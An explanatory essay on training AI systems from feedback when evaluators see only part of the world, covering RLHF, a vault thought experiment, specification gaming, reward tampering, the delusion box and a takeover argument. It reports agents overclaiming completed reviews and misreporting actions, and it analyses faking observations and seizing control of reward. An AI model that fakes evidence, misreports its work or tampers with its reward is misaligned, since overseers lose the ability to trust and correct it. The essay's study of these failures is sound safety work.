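# Can training feedback be good when its provider sees only part of the world?

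## Training by feedback, and what the feedback provider sees

Developers train many AI systems by scoring what the systems do and adjusting them so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The scores can come from people, programs such as software tests, or other AI models. "Evaluator" and "feedback provider" both mean whoever or whatever gives the score. Evaluators rarely see everything a system does, and they see even less of the consequences. For example, someone who rates a chatbot's answer has usually not checked its sources, and a software test covers only the cases its programmer thought of.

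When an evaluator sees only part of the world, a good outcome and a bad one may look the same to them. If so, both get the same score, and training does nothing to favour the good one. Some people conclude that a capable enough system can always game this kind of feedback. Whether they are right depends on what evaluators miss and how training uses their scores.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical scores by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains it with a thermostat that has to learn to keep a room at 70°F. The state here is the room's current temperature. At each moment the thermostat takes an action, turning the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 if the temperature is within two degrees of the target or 0 otherwise. Its policy is its rule for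 picking an action in each state. At first the policy is more or less random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds, training strengthens the choices that led to more reward, until the heater goes on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole course of events, often with later rewards counting slightly less. Because chance affects what happens, the usual aim is to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over all the courses of events a policy might lead to, weighted by their probabilities.

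The thermostat's reward is easy to write down because somebody has already decided that only temperature matters. If the household also cares about the gas bill, the state has to include the gas burnt, since the state means everything about the world that bears on the evaluator's goals. A reward that depends on temperature alone is then a proxy reward, meaning one that stands in for the outcome's true value and agrees with it only in part. The true value is how good the outcome is by the evaluator's own goals, supposing the evaluator knew everything about it.

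### Learning the reward from comparisons

Nobody knows how to write down a reward for most of what people want from AI systems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The paper's method relies on the fact that people can often recognise good behaviour that they can neither define nor demonstrate. It is the origin of modern reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

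Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip they preferred. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict those choices. A second network, the policy, trained on the reward model's output as though it were the real reward. The judging and the training of both networks ran at the same time, so people kept seeing new behaviour. They judged less than 1% of what the system did, taking three to five seconds per comparison, and the reward model supplied the reward for the rest. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human time.

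The set-up for chatbots is simpler in one way. Lambert describes the prompt as the starting state and the whole response as a single action, which gets one reward. The policy begins as a language model that can already write. Developers usually penalise it for moving too far from that starting point, because the reward model is only a proxy and a policy optimised hard enough against it will exploit its mistakes. Training on comparisons is now one stage among several. Another is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program might check the answer to a mathematics problem. But developers of leading models still use comparisons. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning.

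### When comparisons are enough

Getting from choices back to a reward takes an assumption about how people choose. The standard one, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that an evaluator prefers course of events A to course of events B as

P(A over B) = σ(β(G(A) − G(B))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

G is the return measured by the evaluator's own goals. The sigmoid function σ turns any difference in returns into a probability between 0 and 1, and β is a positive number that sets how sharply choices respond to that difference. Evaluators pick two equally good courses equally often. The better one course is than the other, the more reliably they pick it, though never with certainty. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

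We can also use the formula to infer differences in returns from preferences. Suppose β is 1, and evaluators prefer A to B in 73% of comparisons and B to C in 88%. Then, to rounding, A's return must be 1 higher than B's, and B's must be 2 higher than C's. The returns could be 3, 2 and 0, or 103, 102 and 100. More comparisons between these courses can't settle which, because the formula uses only differences in returns.

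Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved the general result behind this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). As Lang, Foote and colleagues restate it in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), if evaluators see each course of events in full, their choice probabilities determine the return of every possible course up to a single additive constant. Unlimited comparisons reveal those probabilities. The proof is the calculation above. The sigmoid never takes the same value twice, so each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return, and one can measure every course against a fixed reference.

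The leftover constant doesn't change which policy is best. Adding 100 to every return, for example, adds 100 to the expected return of every policy. If β is unknown, the scale of the returns is unknown too, but that doesn't change the best policy either. The feedback may not determine how the return divides into rewards at single steps, but the best policy depends only on the return. Feedback therefore works in this case, because a learner can recover enough from the evaluators' choices to find the best policy even though the evaluators never state their goals.

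The result depends on evaluators making mistakes. If they always picked the better course, their choices would reveal that A is better than B and B better than C, but not by how much. Those differences can determine which policy is best. Suppose one policy always leads to B, and another leads to A or C with equal chances. If the returns for A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0, the first policy is better, with a return of 2 against an average of 1.5. If the returns are 3, 1 and 0, the order is the same but the second policy is better, with an average of 1.5 against 1. Under the sigmoid model, evaluators err more often when two options are close in value, so their error rates reveal the size of the differences. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and other kinds of error need not carry the same information.

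Real evaluators do not follow the formula exactly. Christiano and colleagues adjusted it by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, since people make mistakes even on easy comparisons. The adjusted formula can still be inverted if the error rate is known. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice model is false in practice but defend it as an optimistic assumption. I think that is the right way to use it here. The model assumes an evaluator with consistent goals, unlimited patience and errors that follow a known pattern, so if feedback fails once the evaluator can no longer see everything, the limited view is the cause.

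### What reaches the evaluator

Lang and colleagues model the evaluator's limited view with an observation function, O, which maps each state s to an observation O(s), the part or trace of the state that reaches the evaluator. The evaluator compares sequences of observations received as events unfold, but still cares about the states behind them. The system sees the full state. Full observation is the special case in which O(s) is s.

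In an everyday case, a user asks an AI agent to research a question. The agent opens web pages, runs commands and writes a report. The state includes what the pages contained, what the commands did, and whether the report matches them. The observation is just the report, which the user rates with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Lang and colleagues point to ChatGPT users who rated answers without seeing the online content behind them.

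Some companies do train on such clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to the model GPT-4o that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal. Cursor, which makes a coding tool with AI agents, turns users' interactions with its model into reward signals and produces a new version of the model about every five hours.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models file-review tasks, such as a security audit, and compared each final response with the record of which files the agent had opened. By a lenient standard, under which one distinctive line from a file counted as opening it, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final response either claimed a full review or did not mention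 the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The experiment did not test whether training on feedback causes this, but it shows that a user who saw only the final response would often have rated a review that was never completed.

The mismatch is subtler when an agent runs a real test that does not support its claim. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent tested a plugin's start-up against a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the user's next attempt hung. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts the failures in users' complaints into types, and 10.3% of those failures involve agents misreporting their own actions.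 Because the figure covers only failures that users complained about, it does not measure how often agents misreport their work in general.

### Not seeing, not understanding, not having time

Evaluators also misjudge things they can see. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) distinguish three sources of bad feedback that are easy to confuse.

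People who give feedback can make mistakes because they can't see everything that matters. In one experiment, people judged flat images of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because on the screen this looked like a grasp. People can also fail to understand what they are judging. In a study by Saunders and others, evaluators with unlimited time still missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries written by a model. Mistakes also happen when people lack time or don't pay attention, which is common among those who earn a fixed sum per comparison.

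Inattention can bias the learned reward as well as add random error. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models this by multiplying the difference in value between two options by a factor for how much attention evaluators pay to it. A near-even split of choices can mean that the options are almost equally good, or that they differ greatly in a way few people notice. The standard choice model treats both cases as a small difference in value. In Xing's example with three items, A is better than B and B is better than C, and a majority gets every pair right. But evaluators attend ten times as closely to the difference between B and C as to the difference between A and C. B therefore beats C by a wide margin while A beats C only narrowly, and the fitted reward ranks B above A.

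One way to tell the sources apart is to imagine giving the evaluator a month and a panel of experts to study the same observation. If they could then distinguish the good outcome from the bad one, the problem was a lack of time or understanding. Otherwise, the observation never contained the necessary information, which is the problem of partial observation proper. The boundary blurs in practice, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge: a ten-thousand-line log that nobody reads is in effect unseen. They class the difficulty of judging hard tasks as fundamental, but partial observation as tractable, meaning that better methods within RLHF could address it. Calling it tractable seems optimistic for systems whose actions have effects that no one can record.

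Some feedback is bad for other reasons. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. Users could already read these replies in full, so full observation would not have prevented the problem. According to OpenAI, user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and the update's new reward signals together weakened the main one, which had kept flattery in check.

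### Three senses of "good feedback"

Feedback can be good in at least three senses, and an objection to it in one sense may leave the others standing.

Feedback may rank outcomes correctly, meaning that an outcome with more true value always scores higher than one with less. This does not depend on which system trains on the scores.

The feedback may have a good maximum, meaning that the policy with the highest expected return under the feedback also does well by true value. A correct ranking does not guarantee this, as the choice between B and the gamble on A or C illustrates. A correct ranking is also not necessary, because a reward could put a hundred mediocre outcomes in the wrong order and still be maximized by a good policy.

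Or the feedback may train a good system, meaning that the policy training actually produces does well by true value. Skalse and colleagues note that practical reinforcement learning algorithms aren't guaranteed to find the best policy, and chatbot training deliberately limits optimization by penalizing drift from the starting model. A reward with a terrible maximum might therefore produce a decent system if training never gets near that maximum, and training might get stuck at a bad policy even when the reward's maximum is excellent. Researchers disagree about how far trained systems come to pursue reward at all.

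*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. Such a proxy would be safe to optimize however far training went. The paper shows that a proxy can meet this condition across all policies, including those that choose actions at random with any probabilities, only if one of the two rewards is constant or both rank every policy alike. Across a finite set of policies, less trivial unhackable pairs always exist, so a proxy's safety depends partly on which policies the system could come to follow.

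## The argument that outcomes which look alike must earn the same reward

The case against training on partial feedback rests on five premises:

1. The reward depends only on what the evaluator observes.
2. Some states differ in true value but give the evaluator the same observation.
3. The system can bring about the worse of two such look-alike states.
4. Bringing about the worse state is at least as easy, or at least as reliable, as bringing about the better one.
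5. Training finds this route to reward and keeps the system on it.

If all five hold, training produces a system that scores well and does badly by the evaluator's own goals.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that two states that look alike must earn the same reward, even if one is better. If reward depends only on observations, then the reward for a state s is R(s) = r(O(s)), where r is the rule that turns observations into scores. When the states s and s′ look alike, O(s) equals O(s′), so every possible r gives both the same score. A wiser evaluator would use a better rule, but it would still score the two states equally. An evaluator whose scores vary at random would give both states the same distribution of scores.

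Such a reward doesn't favor the worse state either. The system may still end up in the better one because it can't reach the worse one, because the worse one takes more work, or because it never happened to try the worse one during training. Premises 3 to 5 rule these possibilities out. They are claims about a particular system, its surroundings and its training, so they can hold for one system and fail for another.

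In RLHF, the reward model may receive more information than the evaluator had. Its input might include an agent's whole log, for instance, while the user who gave the thumbs-up read only the final report. That alone doesn't get around premise 1, because the reward model is trained on the evaluator's choices. Lang and colleagues show that if each state always produces the same observation, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns to give the same return to courses of events that look the same to the evaluator.

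### A vault watched by a camera

Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and an evaluator scores it by looking at the image from one camera. This is a cut-down version of SmartVault, a thought experiment from research on getting AI systems to report what evaluators cannot see. Four states matter, and the true values here are only illustrative:

| State | What the camera shows | True value |
|---|---|---|
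| Diamond safe, nobody hurt | Diamond | 1 |
| Diamond gone, in plain view | No diamond | 0 |
| Diamond gone, picture of it held before the lens | Diamond | 0 |
| Diamond safe, guard hurt off camera | Diamond | −1 |

The system can follow one of four policies. If it guards honestly, the diamond stays in place 90% of the time, and a thief takes it on camera the other 10%. It can instead let the diamond be taken and hold up a picture of it, so that the camera seems to show the diamond 99% of the time. It can use force on anyone who comes near, including guards, which keeps the diamond in view 99% of the time but leaves a guard hurt off camera. Or it can leave the door open, and the camera always shows an empty stand.

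Let x be the reward when the evaluator sees a diamond and y the reward when they don't.

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| Guard honestly | 0.90x + 0.10y | 0.90 |
| Hold up a picture | 0.99x + 0.01y | 0 |
| Use force | 0.99x + 0.01y | −0.99 |
| Leave the door open | y | 0 |

No choice of x and y makes honest guarding the best policy. The picture earns 0.09(x − y) more than honest guarding when x is greater than y, and leaving the door open earns 0.9(y − x) more when y is greater than x. If x equals y, every policy earns the same, so training on the reward can't favor any of them. Mixing policies at random doesn't help, because a mixture only earns an average of what its parts earn.

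Lang and colleagues give a similar example in an appendix. The best of three actions occasionally goes wrong and produces a visibly different result, while a worse action produces the good-looking result every time. However the evaluator ranks the two observations, one of the two worse actions scores at least as well as the best one.

If the system can no longer place pictures or hurt guards, only honest guarding and the open door remain. With x = 1 and y = 0, honest guarding earns 0.9 and the open door earns nothing, so the reward that failed earlier is now adequate, even though the evaluator sees no more than before and scores images in the same way. Later sections discuss which limits on capability could have this effect in practice.

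The result also depends on how often the picture fools the camera. If it did so only 80% of the time, honest guarding would earn more than cheating (0.9 versus 0.8). A system that can combine policies might guard honestly and also keep a picture ready in case of theft. That would earn 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.999, more than any policy in the table. The diamond would be as safe as under honest guarding, but the evaluator would see only one in a hundred thefts. So the policy with the highest reward may still be useful while hiding its failures.

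*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates a result from Lang and colleagues on how misleading a winning policy has to be. A policy's evaluation error is its expected reward minus its expected true value. If a worse policy earns the highest reward, its error must exceed the best policy's error by at least the true value lost. With x = 1 and y = 0, honest guarding has an error of 0, the picture has an error of 0.99, and the true value lost is 0.9. Li and colleagues see the same problem in language-model agents, which evaluators judge mainly by final outcomes. They propose letting a second model read the full record of what the agent did, which means dropping premise 1.

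### A robot that covers dirt

The vault example shows what the highest-scoring policy would be, but not whether training would find it. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a small case in which training does find it. A simulated robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin, which is the real goal, or throw a rug over it. A sensor counts the squares that look clean, but it can't tell a covered square from a clean one.

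Osei first scripted two robots and ran them on 20 random layouts. The one that always covered dirt finished with a sensor score of 24.0 and disposed of nothing. The one that always used the bin finished with 23.9 and disposed of 3.6 patches on average. The scores are nearly equal, so it matters more which behaviour is easier to learn. Covering dirt takes one action, and a robot trying things at random soon finds it. Proper disposal takes several moves, and dropping the dirt in the bin at the end doesn't itself raise the sensor's count. A neural network trained on the sensor's score covered two patches and put none in the bin.

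Osei then penalised the robot for covering dirt or finishing with dirt still in hand, and mixed in demonstrations of proper disposal. The retrained robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. Both training results come from a single layout. More importantly, the penalty depends on detecting when the robot covers dirt, which the sensor can't do. Osei repaired the reward by adding information, which is consistent with the claim that scoring the same information differently would not be enough.

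### Turner's ideal judge

The vault's evaluator scores crudely, but even a nearly perfect one would fail. In *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner imagines a reward that takes an image from the agent's camera and returns the score that a moral and intelligent person would give after considering it at length. This reward still fails because many states can produce the same image, and the image doesn't show which of them is real. A black image could mean almost anything, and an image of people dying could be real or doctored.

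Turner concludes that a reward can't be aligned on its own, only within an environment. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, illustrates this with a robot that should gather all the blue blocks in a room. A reward for having blue in view might work well if the robot can only pick up and move blocks, but it won't work if the robot also has a brush and blue paint. Designers therefore have to think about everything the system could do, as well as what they want. In a reply to a reader, Turner stresses that the worry is that there might be no available reward whose best policy does good things, not that designers might reward bad things.

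The post's claim covers only farsighted agents that can work out the best policy, and rewards that grade a single moment or a short run of moments. Turner expects the problem to ease when observations are rich, and notes that it disappears when states are fully visible. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) contains a simple construction that supports the last point. If the reward is 0 for the action you want in each state and −1 for any other, only the policy you want is best. Whoever writes that reward must already know the right action in every state.

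Turner also exempts methods that grade histories, such as the video-clip comparisons of Christiano and colleagues. In the vault example, if putting up the picture blacks out the lens for a second, every later image looks fine, but the history "diamond, black, diamond" differs from an unbroken view. An evaluator can make honest guarding best again by giving that history a low score. But if the system can put up the picture without a flicker, the whole histories look alike too, and the argument applies to them as it did to single images. Lang and colleagues analyse this case. Richer observations have the same limit. A second camera removes some look-alikes, perhaps all of the ones that matter, but someone has to check whether any that matter remain.

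Histories can matter even when the evaluator sees everything. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that no reward that depends only on the present moment can capture certain tasks. One such task, from *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, is "always go in the same direction". If always going north and always going south are both best under such a reward, then north and south are both best moves in every state. Wandering back and forth is then also best, because the reward doesn't take earlier moves into account.

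Methods that judge the policy itself are also exempt. Lang and colleagues point out that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the system chooses its actions, and how the world responds, could score it correctly without observing anything, by calculating the expected return. They call this case unrealistic, but it shows how much the argument depends on premise 1.

Turner no longer endorses the post's assumption that rewards specify a system's goals, and now describes rewards as reinforcing parts of the system during training. This bears on premise 5, about what training finds and keeps, but doesn't affect the result that states that look alike earn the same reward.

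### A trivial point, with exceptions

Alex Cloud, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks the core of the argument is "somewhat trivial". In a comment on Lang and colleagues' paper, Cloud notes that evaluators could know the exact value of every state and still do arbitrarily badly, because two states with different values can produce the same observation (*All of cloud's Comments + Replies*). No reward based on observations can then make a system prefer the better state. Leon Lang agreed in a reply.

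Cloud is right about premises 1 and 2, and their consequence can be proved in one line. But Cloud allows an exception where the world has "certain structure". The vault without pictures is one example, and a vault where every theft trips a visible alarm would be another. A later section covers theorems about when such structure is enough, but it is much harder to tell whether a real task has it.

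*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a task in which an agent moves on a grid with two target squares, a diamond it should reach and a ghost it should avoid. In each episode the evaluator could check only some squares, and the agent could tell which ones. When the agent finished on an unchecked target, its reward could not depend on whether that target was the diamond or the ghost. The researchers trained one agent with a reward of −1 for reaching a checked ghost and +1 for reaching any other target. It learned to avoid ghosts on checked squares and to head for nearby ghosts on unchecked ones.

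Cloud and colleagues' own method instead used the same checks to choose which part of the agent's network to update. The network had separate modules for diamonds and ghosts, and each checked episode updated only the module for the target the agent had reached. Afterwards the researchers steered the agent with the diamond module alone. With 5% of squares open to checking, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much checking. Cloud and colleagues describe the setting as simplistic and narrow, but the result shows a gap in the pessimistic argument, which covers only what a reward can express. Developers can also use feedback for purposes other than setting a reward.

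### Mistaken values and badly chosen proxies

Feedback can also go wrong when the judge sees everything. A judge who cares only about the diamond might watch the system injure a guard and still approve. A judge with better values would fix that, but wouldn't solve the problem of the camera in the vault, because Turner's judge already has good values and sees only what the camera shows.

A proxy reward can also leave out something visible, as the thermostat's reward left out the gas bill. The theorems by Skalse, Howe and colleagues on unhackable proxies do not involve hidden states. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to their theorem about finite sets of policies the condition that the counts of how often each policy visits each state must not all lie on one line.

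A designer can distinguish a badly chosen proxy from a view that is too narrow by keeping the evaluator's view fixed and changing the scores in any way, including by scoring whole histories. If some new scoring makes the intended policy best, the old proxy was badly chosen; otherwise, the view is too narrow. The thermostat passes this test if its designer adds a penalty for gas use and the evaluator can read the meter. The vault fails it when the picture is put up without leaving a trace, because the calculation with x and y covers every possible scoring.

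### People supervise each other on partial information

Employers see little of what their staff do, and patients see little of what their doctors do, yet supervision of this kind often works. This is a good objection to the claim that partial feedback always fails. It doesn't affect the result from premises 1 and 2, because an employer who sees only the camera image also can't give the better of two look-alike nights a higher reward. It shows that the other conditions often don't hold for people.

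To fool the camera, a night watchman would have to fake a convincing picture, get it past his colleagues and hope that nobody opened the vault. Most watchmen would not hurt a colleague even if nobody could find out, because their decency doesn't come from the scoring system. Employers also rarely rely on the camera alone. They ask for references and get to know people, so they judge something closer to the watchman's policy than to the image.

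Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, offer a way to quantify the role of shared goals. In their model, a worker or AI system divides a fixed amount of effort among several aspects of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the score drives behaviour, as opposed to goals the worker already shares with the evaluator. If an aspect has true importance w and the score gives it weight r, the worker acts as though its importance were λr + (1 − λ)w. If the evaluation misses an aspect, r is zero and only (1 − λ)w remains.

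In a simple example, two aspects are equally important but the evaluation covers only one, w and r both equal 1, and the quality of each aspect is the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal is an even split. If λ is 0.2, the uncovered aspect gets 39% of the effort and total quality falls by only 0.6%. If λ is 0.9, it gets 1% of the effort and total quality falls by 23%. Wang and Huang prove that some loss is inevitable whenever λ is above 0 and the evaluation misses something, but the loss can be small enough to accept, roughly as it is with a decent employee whose appraisals miss part of the job.

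Human supervision also fails in the way the model predicts. Wang and Huang build on 1991 work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers paid by results have reason to shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. What protects employers may not carry over to AI systems. A system might fake an image with far less effort than a watchman could, and training on the score may itself shape the goals that would otherwise restrain the system.

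Wang and Huang expect evaluation to cover a smaller share of what can go wrong as AI agents gain tools, because each pair of tools that interact adds a possible failure. Ten tools make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, while spending on evaluation is unlikely to grow as fast. But their count weights trivial and vital aspects of quality equally, so evaluators who choose well what to check could miss most aspects and still catch the most important failures.

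## Faked observations

When the system in the vault held a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, it changed what the evaluator saw without changing the evaluator or the scoring rule. Systems can also interfere with their feedback at other points, and a remedy that works at one point may have no effect at another.

### From the world to the reward

Suppose someone watches the vault's footage each morning and scores the night. What happened to the diamond and the guards is part of the state. The camera picks up some of it, a disk stores the images, the viewer gives a score, and the training software turns the score into a reward. Interference is possible at every link:

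| Link | What interference means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| World | Changing the state where the evaluator can't see it | Hurting a guard off camera |
| Sensor | Making the sensor pick up something misleading | Holding a picture before the lens |
| Record | Changing what the sensor stored | Swapping in last night's footage |
| Evaluator | Changing how the evaluator judges | Persuading the viewer that the diamond is worthless |
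| Reward | Changing the number, or the code that produces it | Overwriting the stored score |

Faking an observation means interfering with the sensor or the record. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. The reward function is unchanged and still rewards cars that seem to have arrived. By contrast, a recommendation algorithm changes the evaluator when it puts users in a mood to click "like" more often, and an agent changes the reward itself when it replaces its reward function with one that always gives the maximum.

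These cases can overlap, because faking an observation usually means changing something in the world. When Osei's robot threw a rug over the dirt, it changed both the room and the sensor's reading. It can also be hard to say what counts as tampering with a sensor. A camera with a picture taped in front of it still works, since it shows whatever is in front of the lens. Everitt and colleagues therefore look at how the observation relates to the features of the state that matter for the task. An agent tampers if it changes that relation beyond the range the designers intended. Turning the camera may be within that range, but taping a picture to it is not. Recognising a fake therefore requires knowing what the observation was supposed to indicate.

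Researchers often call this kind of interference wireheading, though they don't all define the term the same way. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses it for any manipulation of the process that measures reward. The paper says the label matters because designers can fix a badly specified reward by specifying a better one, but to prevent wireheading they have to keep the system from controlling its reward signal.

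### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau asked in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* which kinds of ideal agent would fake their own observations if they could. Their agents all have unlimited computing power and always take the action with the highest expected utility, and they differ only in what they value. A "delusion box" sits between each agent and the world. It is a program, written by the agent, that can replace each observation coming from the world with another.

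A reinforcement-learning agent values its reward, which arrives as part of its observation and lies between 0 and 1. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Let p be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it would earn without using the box. Using the box then earns at least p on average. Not using it earns at most pr + (1 − p), since the agent might get full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

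p > 1 / (2 − r).

If the reward for honest work is 0.5, the agent will switch to using the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If the reward is 0.9, it will switch by the time it is 91% sure. A higher reward for honest work can delay the switch, but an agent that is certain the box exists will use it as long as the reward for honest work is below the maximum.

A goal-seeking agent values reaching a goal but judges success by its observations. In Ring and Orseau's version, the agent can alter those observations with a "delusion box", and the value of success halves with every step of delay. Suppose the honest route takes ten steps, while a sequence of four observations would look like success. Faking then has the higher expected value if p, the probability that it works, exceeds 2^(4 − 10), or 1/64. A prediction-seeking agent, which values guessing its next observation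 correctly, also uses the box, to make its observations easy to predict.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It values learning about its environment, and it learns very little from the output of a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue this for an agent that already knows how its environment works, and expect one that is still learning to behave similarly. But a knowledge-seeking agent would be useless as a guard, because it doesn't value keeping the diamond in place.

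Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code, so even an agent that fakes its reward faces a threat. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. It fakes the reward but can keep watching for threats because the rest of its observation remains accurate. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents would have to replace their view of the world with invented observations, which would hide threats from them, so survival gives them a reason not to.

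As Everitt and colleagues note, an agent that shares a camera with its reward function may need the camera to find its way around. This gives the agent a reason not to fake what the camera shows. That reason is weaker when the agent and its evaluator have separate observations. For example, an AI agent that writes a misleading report for its user can still read the true results, so it loses no information by misleading the user.

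The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed defining an agent's utility in terms of its model of the world instead of its observations. An agent that values diamonds would then gain nothing from a picture of a diamond if it knew it was looking at a picture. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard grants that this requires an accurate model, but says that agents with inaccurate models will have simpler and more serious problems, just as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer might shoot themselves.

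### Corrupting the function or its inputs

Everitt and colleagues ask when tampering is an instrumental goal, meaning that the agent can tamper and that doing so raises the reward it observes. They draw diagrams of what can influence what. If no chain of causes runs from the agent's actions through its reward function to the reward it is trying to maximize, the agent gains nothing by changing that function. If there is such a chain, the agent may gain something, depending on details that the diagram doesn't show.

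The paper's running example is an agent on a grid that should push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, its reward function initially rewards rocks and penalises diamonds, and is corrected only if the agent passes the user. The agent can also step on squares that switch the value of a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent that plans perfectly will corrupt the reward function by setting both values to +1, then collect everything.

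In another version the function correctly rewards diamonds, but it counts them in the agent's view, which covers only four squares. The agent can corrupt the function's inputs by adding fake diamonds to the view, like little pictures stuck to a camera lens. It earns the most reward by filling its view with fakes and walking to the goal area.

One way to protect the reward function is to have the agent judge all its future plans by its current function, so that it gains nothing from switching to one that gives higher rewards. However, an agent that foresees how a new function would change its behaviour has a reason to protect the old one. In the example, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues' alternative agent plans as though it will always act on its current function. This agent neither avoids the user nor steps on the special squares, and it ends up collecting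 diamonds.

Another approach treats the user's feedback as evidence about a goal that the agent can't change. A related design has the agent follow the reward function the user would have settled on if the agent had behaved in some fixed, safe way. Under either design, the agent benefits from more informative feedback, so it has no reason to corrupt the feedback. It might still go too far to get information, for example by forcibly interrogating the user. An agent that learns the goal directly also relies on its designers to specify how feedback relates to the goal. If they get this wrong, the agent may ignore a valid correction.

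These designs protect the function, but an intact function can still reward fake diamonds. To protect the inputs, Everitt and colleagues first consider rewards that depend on the whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, the reward can be defined so that the agent gets it only by following that policy exactly. In the example, the agent is rewarded for going one step up, then one step right, and then stopping. The designer must already know the right policy, as with the earlier reward of 0 for the right action and −1 for any other. This reward also requires a record of the agent's actions, which the camera in the vault doesn't provide.

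The more promising proposal, which develops Hibbard's idea, is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. After putting fake diamonds in its view, the agent still has reason to keep track of the real ones, because it can clear its view later and needs to predict what it will see. A reward based on those beliefs wouldn't count the fakes.

This only works if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent could form beliefs that the function misreads. Observations must also show, at least sometimes, how the task is going, since the agent can't form accurate beliefs without evidence. Both proposals fit the argument about look-alike outcomes, because they give the reward function more information than the misleading image contains. But reading a trained system's beliefs is itself a hard problem.

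Everitt and colleagues conclude that one can combine these designs so that, under their assumptions, tampering is not an instrumental goal. This would remove the motive to tamper, whereas isolating or encrypting the reward process only makes tampering harder. They doubt that such defences would hold indefinitely as agents become more capable. Even with the combined designs, someone still has to choose a good reward and turn the designs into practical training methods.

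### Would an advanced agent intervene?

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne went further in 2022, arguing that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably act on such an incentive, with catastrophic results. Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He begins with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as a reward. The box is always right, so choosing the wrong goal is not a problem.

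Two explanations fit all the agent's past rewards. The reward might be the number on the box or the number the camera sees. Cohen and Hutter's article for The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, describes testing this by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward will match the paper. The agent then has evidence that its reward comes from what the camera sees, and it pursues that from then on.

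The argument needs six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it tests these hypotheses when the answer is worth the cost.
3. It isn't so strongly biased towards the box explanation that it ignores the camera explanation.
4. Testing is cheap.
5. Some of the actions open to it would give it enough power to secure its reward against interference.
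6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents, including people, wherever winning is possible.

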